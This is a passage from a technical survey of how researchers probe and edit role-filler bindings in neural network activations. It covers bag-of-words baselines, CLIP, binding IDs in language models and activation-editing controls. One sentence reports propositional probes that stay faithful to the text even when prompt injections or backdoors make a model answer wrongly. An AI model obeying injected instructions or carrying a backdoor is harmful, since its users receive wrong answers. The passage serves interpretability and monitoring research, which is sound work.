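$$\hat y = \frac{1}{k} \sum_f \sum_r f \odot r.$$

Unbinding any role gives all $k$ fillers a score of $1/k$, while absent words score about 0. Crosstalk breaks the tie at random. The top-ranked filler is therefore correct with probability $1/k$, and the correct filler is almost always among the top $k$.

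For lists of three nouns from a vocabulary of 77, this probe has an accuracy of 33%, about 26 times the chance level of 1.3%. Its top-3 accuracy is 100%, but the activation contains no bindings. Permuting the activations wouldn't reveal this, because it would lower accuracy to about 1.3% and make 33% look even more impressive.

A detection threshold doesn't help either. Each of the three fillers has a cosine of 0.33 with the unbound vector, well above a threshold of 0.1. With true bindings and a perfect map, the right filler would have a cosine of 0.58 and the other two would be near 0, so the full set of scores is more informative than the highest score alone.

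In sentences such as "cats chase dogs", only one word can be the verb. A probe given only a bag of fillers can therefore identify the verb with 100% accuracy, but it has to guess which noun is the subject and which is the object, so its accuracy is 50% for each. The average over the three roles is 67%, which overstates how much the bag reveals about who did what to whom.

### Tests that a bag fails

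The simplest correction is to restrict cleanup to the fillers present in the input. A bag then scores $1/k$ regardless of codebook size, and this becomes the chance level.

A confusion table gives more detail by recording where the wrong fillers came from. Here are three hypothetical probes, each asked for the second noun of three:

| Probe | First noun | Second noun | Third noun | Noun not in the list |
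| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good bindings, faint contents | 1% | 60% | 1% | 38% |
| Blurred positions | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Bag | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% |

The first two probes have the same accuracy but make opposite errors. When the first picks a noun from the list, it is nearly always the right one, while the second identifies the nouns in the list but mixes up their places.

Swapped pairs are the most direct test. If the activation is a pure bag of fillers, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have identical activations, so the probe gives the same answer for both and is right on exactly one. Its accuracy on single sentences is 50%, but it never gets both sentences in a pair right. Random guessing also averages 50% on single sentences but gets both right a quarter of the time, so scoring whole pairs distinguishes a bag from random guessing.

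A researcher can also compare the two activations without fitting a map. If they follow a role-filler code, all terms except the two nouns cancel:

$$h(\text{cats chase dogs}) - h(\text{dogs chase cats}) = W\,\mathrm{vec}\big[(\text{cats} - \text{dogs}) \otimes (r_{\text{subj}} - r_{\text{obj}})\big].$$

In the earlier worked example, this difference is the matrix with rows (0.4, −2.8) and (−0.2, 1.4), the outer product of (−2, 1) and (−0.2, 1.4). For a bag of fillers, the difference is zero. The formula also predicts that the difference for cats and dogs plus the difference for dogs and cows should equal the difference for cats and cows. A nonzero difference shows that the activation depends on the arrangement. If the differences also add up this way, that is evidence that the activation is a sum of role-filler contributions.

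Two baselines help with less balanced data. One is a classifier that receives only a list of the words present and predicts the filler of each role. Its accuracy estimates $A_{\text{bag}}$, including what it gains from knowing that chefs cook onions and not the reverse. The other is a map from the activation to a bag-only target, such as cats + chase + dogs. It shows how well the words can be read from the activation, which matters because a probe can't assign a role to a word it can't find. If the role probe does no better than a guess based on these words, it has found no bindings.

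If each filler letter occurs only once in a list, a probe that decodes the first two letters can get the third by elimination. Elimination doesn't work with lists that repeat a letter, such as A A B, A B A and B A A, because they contain the same letters in the same numbers. Comparing A B A with A B B tests whether the activation encodes how many times each letter occurs, since both lists contain the same set of letters.

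### Word order in place of roles

Swapped pairs rule out a bag, but they leave open which roles the activation uses. In "cats chase dogs", cats are the first noun, the grammatical subject and the ones doing the chasing. Paraphrases separate these:

| Sentence | First noun | Subject of "chase" | Doer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "cats chase dogs" | cats | cats | cats |
| "dogs are chased by cats" | dogs | dogs | cats |
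| "it is dogs that cats chase" | dogs | cats | cats |

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on active sentences, tests it on passive ones, and counts how often it identifies the doer. A probe that reads the doer scores 100%, one that reads the first noun or the subject scores 0%, and one that reads only a bag of fillers scores 50%. The third sentence distinguishes a probe that reads the first noun from one that reads the subject. Each sentence also needs a version with the nouns swapped, so that "cats" and "dogs" are the correct answer equally often.

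Training a probe on both active and passive sentences makes the result harder to interpret. A probe with hidden layers could learn to use word order and voice to pick the first noun in active sentences and the second in passive ones, so it could find the doer even if the activation doesn't encode that role. A linear probe can't apply this rule to an activation that simply adds up word order and voice, because its preference for the first noun would have to reverse with the voice.

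Word order is a serious alternative explanation to grammatical roles. In tests by McCoy and colleagues on varied sentences, positional roles fitted the activations better than grammatical ones.

### Sentence encoders and the bag of words

McCoy and colleagues (2018) tested four networks that turn a sentence into one vector: InferSent, Skip-thought, SPINN and a model trained to rate the sentiment of film reviews. For three of them, the table shows how often a classifier made the same prediction from the original vector as from a reconstruction based on either a bag of words or the best structured scheme.

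| Encoder | Sentiment, paraphrase, similarity: bag | Best structured | Inference: bag | Best structured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skip-thought | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Sentiment model | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| SPINN | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.76 |

Roles clearly help only in the inference task, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Tree roles are the best fit for both the sentiment model and SPINN, which combine words along a parse tree. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the encoders hold a bag of words plus some incomplete structural information.

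A bag of fillers could also approximate even an encoder with excellent bindings, because the reconstruction models learned from ordinary sentences, in which the words usually suggest the arrangement. For example, a sentence containing "man", "plays" and "guitar" usually means that the man plays the guitar. Similarly, sentiment classification rarely depends on who did what.

McCoy and colleagues also ran a more controlled test, with analogies that hold only under certain roles. One example is

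$$\text{I see now} - \text{I see} = \text{you know now} - \text{you know}.$$

With left-to-right roles, everything cancels except "now" in third place, so the equation holds. It also holds for a bag of fillers. It fails with right-to-left roles because adding "now" changes the role of every other word.

They measured the distance between the two sides of each analogy as a fraction of the average distance between vectors. For analogies that should hold for a bag, this ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, whereas a pure bag would give zero. For analogies that should hold with bidirectional roles, which count from both ends, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.44. So all four encoders hold some information about order, but none follows bidirectional roles closely.

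### CLIP loses bindings when it compares images with text

OpenAI's CLIP encodes images and text separately, then scores how well a caption fits an image by the cosine between their vectors. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested whether CLIP could distinguish captions such as "an orange square and a blue triangle" from versions with the colours swapped. On three synthetic datasets, CLIP chose the right caption in 50 to 58% of cases, about what a bag-of-words model would achieve.

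But this score depends on two vectors and on how well they match, so Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear probes on each encoder separately. They used scenes with two objects and trained one probe per object to predict its attribute.

| Dataset | Caption choice | Image probes | Text probes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLEVR (coloured shapes) | 0.58 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| PUG:SPAR (animals) | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
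| PUG:SPARE (animals, attributes independent of position) | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

In PUG:SPAR, some attributes occur only on the left and others only on the right, so a probe can infer an animal's attribute from its position. Koishigarina and colleagues made the third dataset, PUG:SPARE, to remove this shortcut, and the image probes still reached 0.95.

They compare these scores with random guessing, which gives 0.12 for eight attributes. A more relevant baseline is 0.5, because a probe that could detect both colours but not match them to objects would be right half the time. CLIP's vectors score well above 0.5.

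Koishigarina and colleagues also trained new encoders to predict only which attributes were present, expecting this to produce a bag. Probes on these encoders scored 0.66 for images and 0.85 for text. Both scores are well above 0.5, the most a bag should allow, so the encoders must have kept some bindings. (Scenes with two objects of the same colour would raise that limit only to about 0.56, if eight colours were equally common.) The training objective doesn't reward an encoder for discarding bindings. The researchers nevertheless take the gap between these scores and CLIP's as confirmation that a bag lacks the necessary structure. A sum of word vectors without positions would be a cleaner baseline.

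In another experiment, linear classifiers used CLIP's image vectors to detect whether a scene full of green spheres and red cubes also contained a red sphere. They were right more than 80% of the time, even with 35 objects. Koishigarina and colleagues argue that a bag would barely change when one red sphere appears. But if the bag kept counts, a linear classifier could detect the change, because the scene has equal numbers of red things and cubes until the red sphere adds one more red thing. A better comparison would add a red sphere and a green cube to one scene, and a red cube and a green sphere to the other, so that the counts match and only the bindings differ.

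The strongest evidence that the bindings are present comes from Koishigarina and colleagues, who left both encoders unchanged and trained one matrix to apply to the text vectors before the comparison. Accuracy on new examples rose to between 0.94 and 0.97 on the three datasets, so the original failure came mainly from a mismatch between the two encoders. But neither this result nor the probes show what form the bindings take, since any linearly readable code would give similar results.

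### Binding identifiers in language models

Language models have one vector per token, so they can bind two words without putting both in the same vector. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied short texts which say, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. The names and countries are paired arbitrarily, so these texts meet the condition for a binding test.

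They propose that the model marks both members of a pair with the same tag, which they call a binding ID, and adds the tag to the word's own vector:

$$h(\text{entity } e) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad h(\text{attribute } a) = f_A(a) + b_A(k).$$

Here $k$ is 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose tag matches Bob's.

If this hypothesis is right, exchanging the tags of France and Thailand should reverse the pairs without changing the words. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over 500 samples, then added it to one country's activation and subtracted it from the other's. The table shows how often LLaMA-30b still gave the original answers.

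| Change | Question about first person | Question about second person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| Random vectors of the same length, added to both | 97% | 100% |

Exchanging both sets of tags restores the original pairs, as expected. A bag of fillers can't explain this pattern, because the words stay the same throughout.

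The tags seem to record which pair came first when the model processed the text, not simply where a token is when the model looks it up. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the two names' position information, the answers hardly changed.

Tags estimated on one task also worked on others. In texts with three pairs, accuracy was 88% with tags from the same task, 80% with tags from a task about fruits, and 71% with tags from one about coloured shapes, compared with about 30% when the replacement carried no binding information. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) uses a stricter split within a single task, estimating the tags on half of the entities and exchanging them in questions about the other half. The exchange therefore can't depend on anything specific to the entities used to estimate the tags.

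*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) introduced propositional probes, which use this kind of binding information to extract whole statements. From "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", the probes are meant to recover WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple templates, but the probes also worked on texts rewritten as short stories or translated into Spanish. They report that the extracted statements stayed true to the text even when prompt injections, backdoors or gender bias led the model to answer wrongly.

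The test of gender bias is also a good test of binding. One text states that the nurse lives in Singapore and the CEO in Canada, and that the person in Singapore is male and the person in Canada female. A probe that recovered only a bag of fillers and paired them by stereotype would match the CEO with "male" and get this text wrong, but it would do well on texts that fit the stereotype. High accuracy on both kinds of text rules out such a probe.

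### Indices for entities and relations

Real texts often say several things about the same person, so one tag per pair isn't enough. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) used passages with several facts about each person. One passage says "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm", then says that Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. Berlin belongs to the second person and the second relation, so its indices are (2, 2).

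They trained a linear regression to predict both indices from the activation on each attribute, such as "Berlin", at layer 15 of Llama3-8B-Instruct. A handful of directions were enough, and the activations formed a grid when plotted along the best two, with entities along one axis and relations along the other. $R^2$ stayed around 0.95 across 13 patterns of who has which attributes.

An index could simply encode a token's position, so Dai and colleagues reordered the attributes of later entities, or removed some of those attributes, while keeping the original indices. Regressions learned on the altered texts still predicted the indices in the unaltered ones with an $R^2$ of about 0.8, and vice versa. The relation index therefore seems to follow the order in which the text introduced the relations. It also reflects some meaning, because relations with similar meanings had similar activations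 along these directions.

Moving an activation along the index directions changed the model's answers as expected, while moving it along random directions had little effect. On the texts about the nurse and the CEO, the indices gave the right person 95% of the time when the facts matched the stereotype and 94% when they contradicted it. The near-equal scores are good evidence that Dai and colleagues' indices reflect the bindings in the text.

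### Retrieval by position, content and pointer

Experiments with two or three pairs can miss much of how a model binds. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine language models on longer lists of facts, such as who loves which food, and distinguished three ways the models find an answer.

They run the model on two texts and copy the last token's activation from the second run into the first. The first text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", followed by a question about Tim. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The model's answer about the first text then depends on what the copied activation contains.

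| Mechanism | Content of the copied activation | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positional | the second clause | jam |
| Lexical | the name Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to the word "pie" | pie |

With 20 clauses, Gemma-2-2b relied almost entirely on position for the first and last ones. In the middle, position alone accounted for only about 20% of its answers, and many others came from clauses near the right position, which matches the blurred positions in the confusion table above. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms make up for this blur.

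Which of the two mechanisms helps more depends on word order. In "Tim loves tea", the activation on "tea" can contain information about the earlier word "Tim", but not the reverse. The model therefore relies mainly on the reflexive mechanism to answer "Who loves tea?"

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three mechanisms in a formula that predicts the model's probability for each answer. On a scale where 1 means identical distributions, the formula scored 0.95. Position alone scored 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 scored by giving every answer the same probability. They found the same mixture in models from 2 to 72 billion parameters.

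Copying a pointer to "pie" would have the same effect as copying the answer "pie", so to distinguish the two, they replaced "pie" in the second text with "cod", which doesn't occur in the first. Copying the activation at the layer before retrieval didn't make the model answer "cod", since the pointer had nothing to point to in the first text, but copying it one layer later did.

A probe could easily miss this distinction. The copied pointer leads to "pie" even when the word is in a different clause of the first text, so it must contain something that identifies "pie". A probe might therefore recover "pie" from the pointer and wrongly suggest that the model had already retrieved the answer.

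### Which targets fit these codes

Of these results, the indices of Dai and colleagues come closest to a role-filler code, because each attribute occupies a cell given by an entity and a relation. But the roles are mostly numbers assigned by the text, not the words themselves. The lexical mechanism is closer to a key-value code, because it depends on the content of the key.

| Finding | Target that fits | Target that could miss it |
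| --- | --- | --- |
| Binding IDs (Feng and Steinhardt) | Thailand and tag 1, on the token "Thailand" | Bob ⊙ Thailand |
| Indexed cells (Dai and colleagues) | entity 2 ⊙ relation 2 ⊙ Berlin | Jose ⊙ lives in ⊙ Berlin |
| Lexical mechanism (Gur-Arieh and colleagues) | Ann ⊙ ale, on the token "ale" | second clause ⊙ ale |
| Positional mechanism (Gur-Arieh and colleagues) | clause 2, on the last token before retrieval | the answer's content |

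A probe for a target from the right-hand column can fail even if the model has the binding. It can also succeed only because it has learned to translate one code into the other. For example, if Jose is always the second person mentioned in the training texts, the probe can learn to map "entity 2" to the vector for Jose. Placing the same names in different clauses prevents this.

Inputs with repeated words would further distinguish these codes. In "Ann loves pie, Joe loves ale, and Ann loves jam", the key "Ann" leads to both pie and jam, while "third clause" leads only to jam. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use distinct entities throughout, and Dai and colleagues bind each attribute to only one entity and relation, so neither experiment tests this case.

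Adding up the activations of all the tokens before probing them destroys the pairing information in binding IDs. The sum contains Alice, Bob, France, Thailand and the same four tag vectors whichever person goes with which country, so an additive code that binds correctly at each token becomes a bag of fillers. Reading each token separately and then matching the tags preserves the pairs.

Reading only the last token can fail too. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses texts about objects in up to seven boxes. Its probes found no consistent record of the overall state in Llama-3.1-70B's activations at the final token. The paper also warns that a probe can score well without any information about where the objects are, by always answering that an object isn't in the box. If the objects are spread evenly over seven boxes, that answer is right 86% of the time.

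## Testing whether the model uses the decoded structure

A probe can recover a sentence's subject from an activation that nothing else in the network reads. For example, Zhang and McCoy's linear probes identified the subject of 99.9% of test sentences from Qwen3-8B's final-layer activation on the full stop. In a transformer, each layer reads other tokens' activations from the layer below, so no other token reads the final layer's output. The model can use this record of the subject only to predict the word right after the full stop. If a later sentence depends on the subject, the model must get it from other activations.

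### Information that nothing reads

The residual stream is likely to contain information the model no longer uses, because information from an early layer stays in the running sum until a later layer cancels it.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) showed that probes can decode information that is irrelevant to a model's task. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which properties such as tense couldn't help. Probes could still decode these properties, and much of the information came from the pretrained word embeddings.

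In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) tested more directly whether a model uses the information a probe finds. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property from BERT's activations, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no linear classifier could predict the property. They then measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words, and compared this with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. A property's probe accuracy was a poor guide to its importance for BERT's predictions. For instance, probes could tell where phrases began and ended, but removing this information hardly affected the predictions, whereas removing information about parts of speech made them much worse.

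Removing information is not a very specific test of binding, though. If a model performs worse without the directions for grammatical roles, it may have needed them for something other than matching nouns to roles. A more specific test is to edit the activations to change who chases whom, then check whether the model's answer changes to match. Recent studies of role-filler structure mostly take this approach. Researchers now disagree more about which edits prove that a model uses the structure than about whether decoding proves it.

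### Getting from the hypothesis back to the activation

Editing activations through their decoded structure requires a map from role-filler descriptions to activations. The Hyperdimensional Probe maps only from activations to descriptions, which Bronzini and colleagues concede "inherently precludes causal validation". Many activations can produce the same VSA vector, so changing that vector doesn't determine how to change the activation. Their encoder also receives a sum of activations from many layers, so even if a researcher could invert it, they wouldn't know how to divide the resulting change among the layers.

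Bronzini and colleagues also describe preliminary experiments that steer a model's text with a two-way version, though they consider interventions outside their main scope. Steering towards a single concept, such as a particular language, can't test binding, because a model that held only a bag of concepts would respond the same way if "Spanish" became more prominent in the bag.

If the probe's map is linear, a researcher can use its pseudoinverse to edit the activation, as Lee and colleagues did with Othello boards. But the smallest change that produces the desired probe output may differ from the change that a different input would cause. For example, if two parts of the activation both contain the subject and the probe reads only one, the edit leaves the other unchanged.

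A reconstruction model avoids this problem because it learns how the activation itself varies with the input. Replacing a filler in role $r$ changes the activation by

$$\Delta h = W\,\mathrm{vec}\big[(f_{\text{new}} - f_{\text{old}}) \otimes r\big].$$

The edited activation is $h + \Delta h$, which leaves the rest of $h$ unchanged, including any part the reconstruction model doesn't capture. To measure substitution accuracy, one instead replaces the entire activation with its reconstruction.

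### An edit and its controls

In the worked example with cats = (1, 2) and dogs = (3, 1), "cats chase dogs" has a summed matrix with rows (3, −1) and (2, 1). Replacing cats with dogs as the subject adds

$$(2, -1) \otimes (0.6, 0.8) = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 1.6 \\ -0.6 & -0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The result has rows (4.2, 0.6) and (1.4, 0.2), and unbinding either role now gives dogs. To reverse the sentence, the researcher must also replace dogs with cats as the object. The two edits add up to $(\text{dogs} - \text{cats}) \otimes (r_{\text{subj}} - r_{\text{obj}})$, which $W$ then maps to the activation.

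Moving a single filler from one role to another requires more care. If every training sentence has a subject, training determines the subject contributions only up to a shared constant vector. This constant cancels when one subject replaces another or when two nouns exchange roles, but not when a move leaves the subject role empty. Training therefore doesn't determine the size or direction of that edit. Adjectives are safer to move because some training sentences have one and others don't.

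Before applying an edit, the researcher should write down the output they expect if the model uses the binding. The table gives these predictions for "cats chase dogs" and the question "Who is chasing?"

| Edit | Predicted answer |
| --- | --- |
| Replace the subject with dogs | dogs |
| Exchange subject and object | dogs |
| Replace the object with cows | cats |
| Add a random vector of the same length | cats |

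Replacing the object tests whether the edit affects only the object role. After the edit, the model should answer "cows" to "Whom do they chase?", so the researcher can also use this question to check that the edit had an effect.

A control that changes only the bag uses a reconstruction model without roles, adding that model's contribution for "dogs" and subtracting its contribution for "cats". If this changes the answer to "dogs" as often as the subject edit does, the subject edit isn't evidence that the network uses the role. Exchanging the nouns is a stricter test because the bag stays the same, so a reconstruction model without roles predicts no change in the activations.

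Random vectors are a weak control. If the model uses 100 dimensions of a 4,096-dimensional activation for the sentence's structure, on average only 2.4% of a random vector's squared length lies in those dimensions. A better control is the difference between the vectors for two other nouns in the same role, such as owls and foxes, scaled to the same length as the edit being tested. This difference lies in the part of the activation that the reconstruction model uses for subjects, but adding it should not produce the answer "dogs".

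A random control is also more important when few outputs are possible. An edit that merely disrupts the model can easily flip a choice between two names, but it will almost never produce one particular rewritten sentence.

### Moving "clever" in GPT-OSS

Soulos and colleagues introduced these edits in 2020 as "constituent surgery". McCoy and colleagues applied them to all the networks in the DISCOVER study except the small standard transformers, where an edit would overwrite a whole vector. In the small networks that encode a whole list of letters in one vector, nearly all the edits worked, and the network's own decoder produced the output. Edits to the activations on full stops in seven language models also worked well, but a separately trained reader produced the text. Those results are therefore evidence about how the activations are structured, not about whether the language model uses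 that structure.

The experiments on GPT-OSS-20b do test whether the model uses the decoded structure. In one, McCoy and colleagues start with "The spy helped the clever poet" and edit the model's activations so that "clever" describes the spy. If the model uses this structure, it should then carry out its task, such as changing the tense, as if the sentence were "The clever spy helped the poet".

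They hypothesize that each activation contains its own token and all earlier ones, so changing one word requires many edits. To turn "spy" into "astronaut" in "The spy helped the poet.", they edit the activations on "spy", "helped", "the", "poet" and the full stop at all 25 layers. That makes 125 vectors, plus those for the formatting tokens after the sentence. Each edit subtracts the contribution of "spy" to that token's activation and adds the corresponding one for "astronaut".

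They tried 31 types of edit on 100 examples each, and the average accuracy was 90.3%. The table shows the types they describe in detail.

| Task | Edit | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | replace a number | 97.8% |
| Arithmetic | exchange two numbers | 97.8% |
| Python | replace a list element | 99% |
| Python | change the number of repetitions | 100% |
| Python | change which function the program calls | 95% |
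| Python | change which variable the function receives | 96% |
| Python | move a letter to another list | 95.0% |
| Change of tense | move an adjective | 98.0% |
| Change of tense | move a prepositional phrase | 89.2% |
| Change of tense | move a relative clause | 95.8% |

These ten examples average about 96%. If each is one of the 31 types, the other 21 average about 87%, so the examples are somewhat better than the typical edit.

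The relative clauses are the most convincing case. The input is in the past tense, where "who recommended" is the same for singular and plural. When the edit moves the clause from a singular object to a plural subject, the model has to produce "who recommend" instead of "who recommends" in the present-tense output. The edit doesn't specify this verb form, so the model must have derived it from the clause's new position.

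The arithmetic edits suggest when the model does its calculation. In −2 + 3 × −4, replacing 3 with 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34. If the activations already held the product, −12, the edit would also have to change it to −32. The size of that change depends on both factors, but the edit adds the same vector for "8 instead of 3" whatever the other factor is. Since such edits nearly always work, the model probably multiplies while writing the answer, or at least doesn't depend on a product it stored earlier.

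The edits change every layer of the affected input tokens directly, instead of changing an early layer and letting the effect spread. They therefore mainly test how the model reads the input when it generates its answer, and provide less evidence about how the input tokens get their structure from one another.

McCoy and colleagues take the gap between 90.3% and 100% as a sign that the model's structure is only approximately symbolic. Some of the gap may simply reflect mistakes the model makes without any edit. GPT-OSS gets only 76% of syllogisms right on ordinary input, so even a perfect edit to a syllogism could lead to a wrong answer. Running the model on the edited sentences themselves would give the right ceiling for each type of edit.

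### Edits with the wrong role

The paper doesn't report random edits of equal size, but it has a more demanding control. In both of these changes, "popular" moves from the fifth word of the sentence to the eighth:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

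One grammatical change moves the adjective from a phrase attached to the subject to the object itself, while the other moves it from the object to a phrase attached to the object. If the edits worked only by changing word positions, either edit would work on either sentence. McCoy and colleagues tested this in eight settings, with two tasks, two kinds of phrase and both directions of movement. The averages below combine these settings.

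| Phrase in the sentence | Matching edit | Mismatched edit | Range for mismatched edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prepositional phrase | 99% | 2% | 0–7% |
| Relative clause | 99% | 26% | 0–61% |

With prepositional phrases, the wrong edit almost never works, even though it moves the same kind of word between the same positions. General disruption is therefore also unlikely to explain the successful edits. With relative clauses, the wrong edit works up to 61% of the time, so some relative-clause edits seem to rely on word order or on something else the two grammatical roles share.

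GPT-OSS must have learned any position information that the edits change, because it doesn't add position vectors to the residual stream. It uses positions only when it computes how strongly tokens attend to each other.

### Patching without running the second prompt

Zhang and McCoy use binding differences to imitate activation patching, a standard method that copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Their prompts are pairs such as these:

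- "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the"
- "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the"

The model should continue each prompt with the subject of its first sentence. Ordinary patching replaces the activation at one layer and token with the activation from the other prompt and measures how far the output shifts towards the other answer. The constructed version uses a fitted encoder to compute the difference between "linguist" and "actor" in the subject role, then adds it to one prompt's activation to estimate the other's without a second run.

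They compared the two methods at every layer and at all 14 token positions.

| Model | Correlation | Average absolute difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.9998 | 0.00098 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99999 | 0.00052 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.99991 | 0.00135 |

Positions where patching does nothing could inflate these correlations. Zhang and McCoy found that the effective position shifts from the subject in early layers to the final token in late ones, so most of the 14 positions have little effect at any given layer. Suppose one position per layer has an effect of 1 and the others have none. If the constructed patch's effect were typically off by 0.1 at the effective position, the correlation would be 0.995. The correlation would be 1 if every constructed patch had exactly half the effect it should.

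The absolute differences are too small to allow errors that large. If all the error fell on one position in 14, the average error there would be 14 times the table's figure, or about 0.014 for OLMo, 0.007 for Qwen and 0.019 for GPT-OSS. The two methods therefore agree closely even where patching matters, at least after averaging over prompts. Reporting those positions separately, for individual prompts, would show this more directly.

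The agreement still isn't much evidence for binding. At the token "linguist", the model has processed only "the linguist", so the activation depends only on the noun. An encoder fitted at that position can learn a separate vector for each of the 77 nouns. Adding the difference between two of these vectors then replaces everything that differs between the prompts, as ordinary patching does.

The activation at the final token contains much more, but in the late layers the model is about to write "linguist", so changing the subject there may only change the answer it has already retrieved.

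Adding the difference between the mean activation over all prompts about linguists and the mean over all prompts about actors might work just as well, and this method doesn't use roles. If the training sentences contain every combination of subject, verb and object equally often, a large enough encoder trained by least squares learns exactly this difference. The result therefore shows that changing the subject has nearly the same effect on the activation whatever the rest of the sentence is. This is a useful finding about additivity, but it doesn't show that the model composes a reusable noun with a reusable role.

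Prompts that swap the same two nouns would be more informative. The researcher would need to edit activations at a point where the model represents both nouns but has not yet selected the answer. Feng and Steinhardt's swap of binding tags comes closer to this because it leaves the names and countries in the text unchanged.

### When an edit works by an unusual route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe another problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* An edit can produce the predicted output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. A small network is enough to show how. For an input $x$, its activation and output are

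$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The output always equals $x$. The first number contains $x$ but has no effect on the output, and the second would strongly affect it but is always zero, so only the third carries $x$ to the output.

Now suppose a researcher studies only the first two numbers. A probe can read $x$ perfectly from the first. If the input is 1 and the researcher replaces both numbers with those from a run with input 5, the activation becomes (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1. This correctly shows that the model doesn't use $x$ from these two numbers.

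The researcher can also copy only the component along the direction (1, 1). This adds to both numbers half the difference between the inputs, so the activation becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The edit has exactly the predicted effect, but only because it sets the second number to 2, a value it never has in ordinary runs. Makelov and colleagues found similar effects in language models recalling facts and working out which of two people received something.

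Distributed alignment search (DAS) can run into this problem. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). DAS learns a rotation of the activation so that copying a few of the rotated coordinates between runs changes the output as a causal hypothesis predicts. The training rewards successful edits and does not penalize using the direction (1, 1).

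In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it would also exclude some intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the practical examples of illusions to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the method. Makelov and colleagues didn't reject subspace edits altogether, and presented a case where one agreed with earlier work on the model's mechanism.

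DISCOVER has some protection against this problem. McCoy and colleagues point out that DAS trains directly for successful interventions, while their method trains only to reconstruct activations and applies the edits afterwards. In the small network, a reconstruction model of the first two numbers would learn that $x$ changes the first and leaves the second at zero, so an edit based on that model would correctly fail.

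The protection isn't complete. Errors in the fit, or increasing an edit's strength until it works, can push an activation in directions that ordinary inputs don't use. To check for this, the researcher can run the model on the sentence the edit is meant to imitate and measure whether the edit moved the activation closer to the one that sentence produces.

Reconstruction also has a disadvantage compared with DAS. If the researcher fits all three numbers, changing the input from 1 to 5 adds 4 to the first and third numbers. The edit succeeds, but it doesn't show that only the third matters. DAS can search for a smaller set of directions that is enough for the edit to succeed, and it doesn't need a description of the whole activation. Because DAS is trained to make its edits succeed, they have to be tested on new inputs, preferably with fillers that weren't in the training data.

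### When an edit fails

A failed edit shows only that one particular change in one place wasn't enough to alter the output, so the model may still use the information. In the small network, for example, changing the first number does nothing, but the output depends entirely on $x$, which the network reads from the third number.

For example, McCoy and colleagues repeated their edits to GPT-OSS on the target tokens alone, leaving the traces of those tokens in other activations unchanged. Replacing a word still worked almost as well as before, but accuracy dropped substantially when they moved a word to another role. These local edits alone might have suggested that the model doesn't use the roles. The complete edits suggest instead that the model spreads information about structure over many tokens, so changing one copy leaves the others in conflict with it.

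Replacing the whole activation at the same layers and tokens helps narrow down the cause. The replacement should come from a run on the sentence the edit is meant to imitate.

| Whole activation replaced | One binding edited | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted output | Predicted output | the model uses something that the edit changed |
| Predicted output | No change | the roles, the fillers or the map back miss what the model reads |
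| No change | No change | the information is idle here, or other copies are enough |
| No change | Predicted output | the edit uses a pathway that is normally inactive |

If neither change has any effect, the researcher can edit more layers and tokens together. If replacing whole activations works everywhere and the binding edit fails, a different role scheme may help. The researcher can also test the edit on a decoder trained to read the binding from the same activations. If the decoder's output doesn't change either, the edit probably never changed the binding, so its failure doesn't show whether the model uses the binding.
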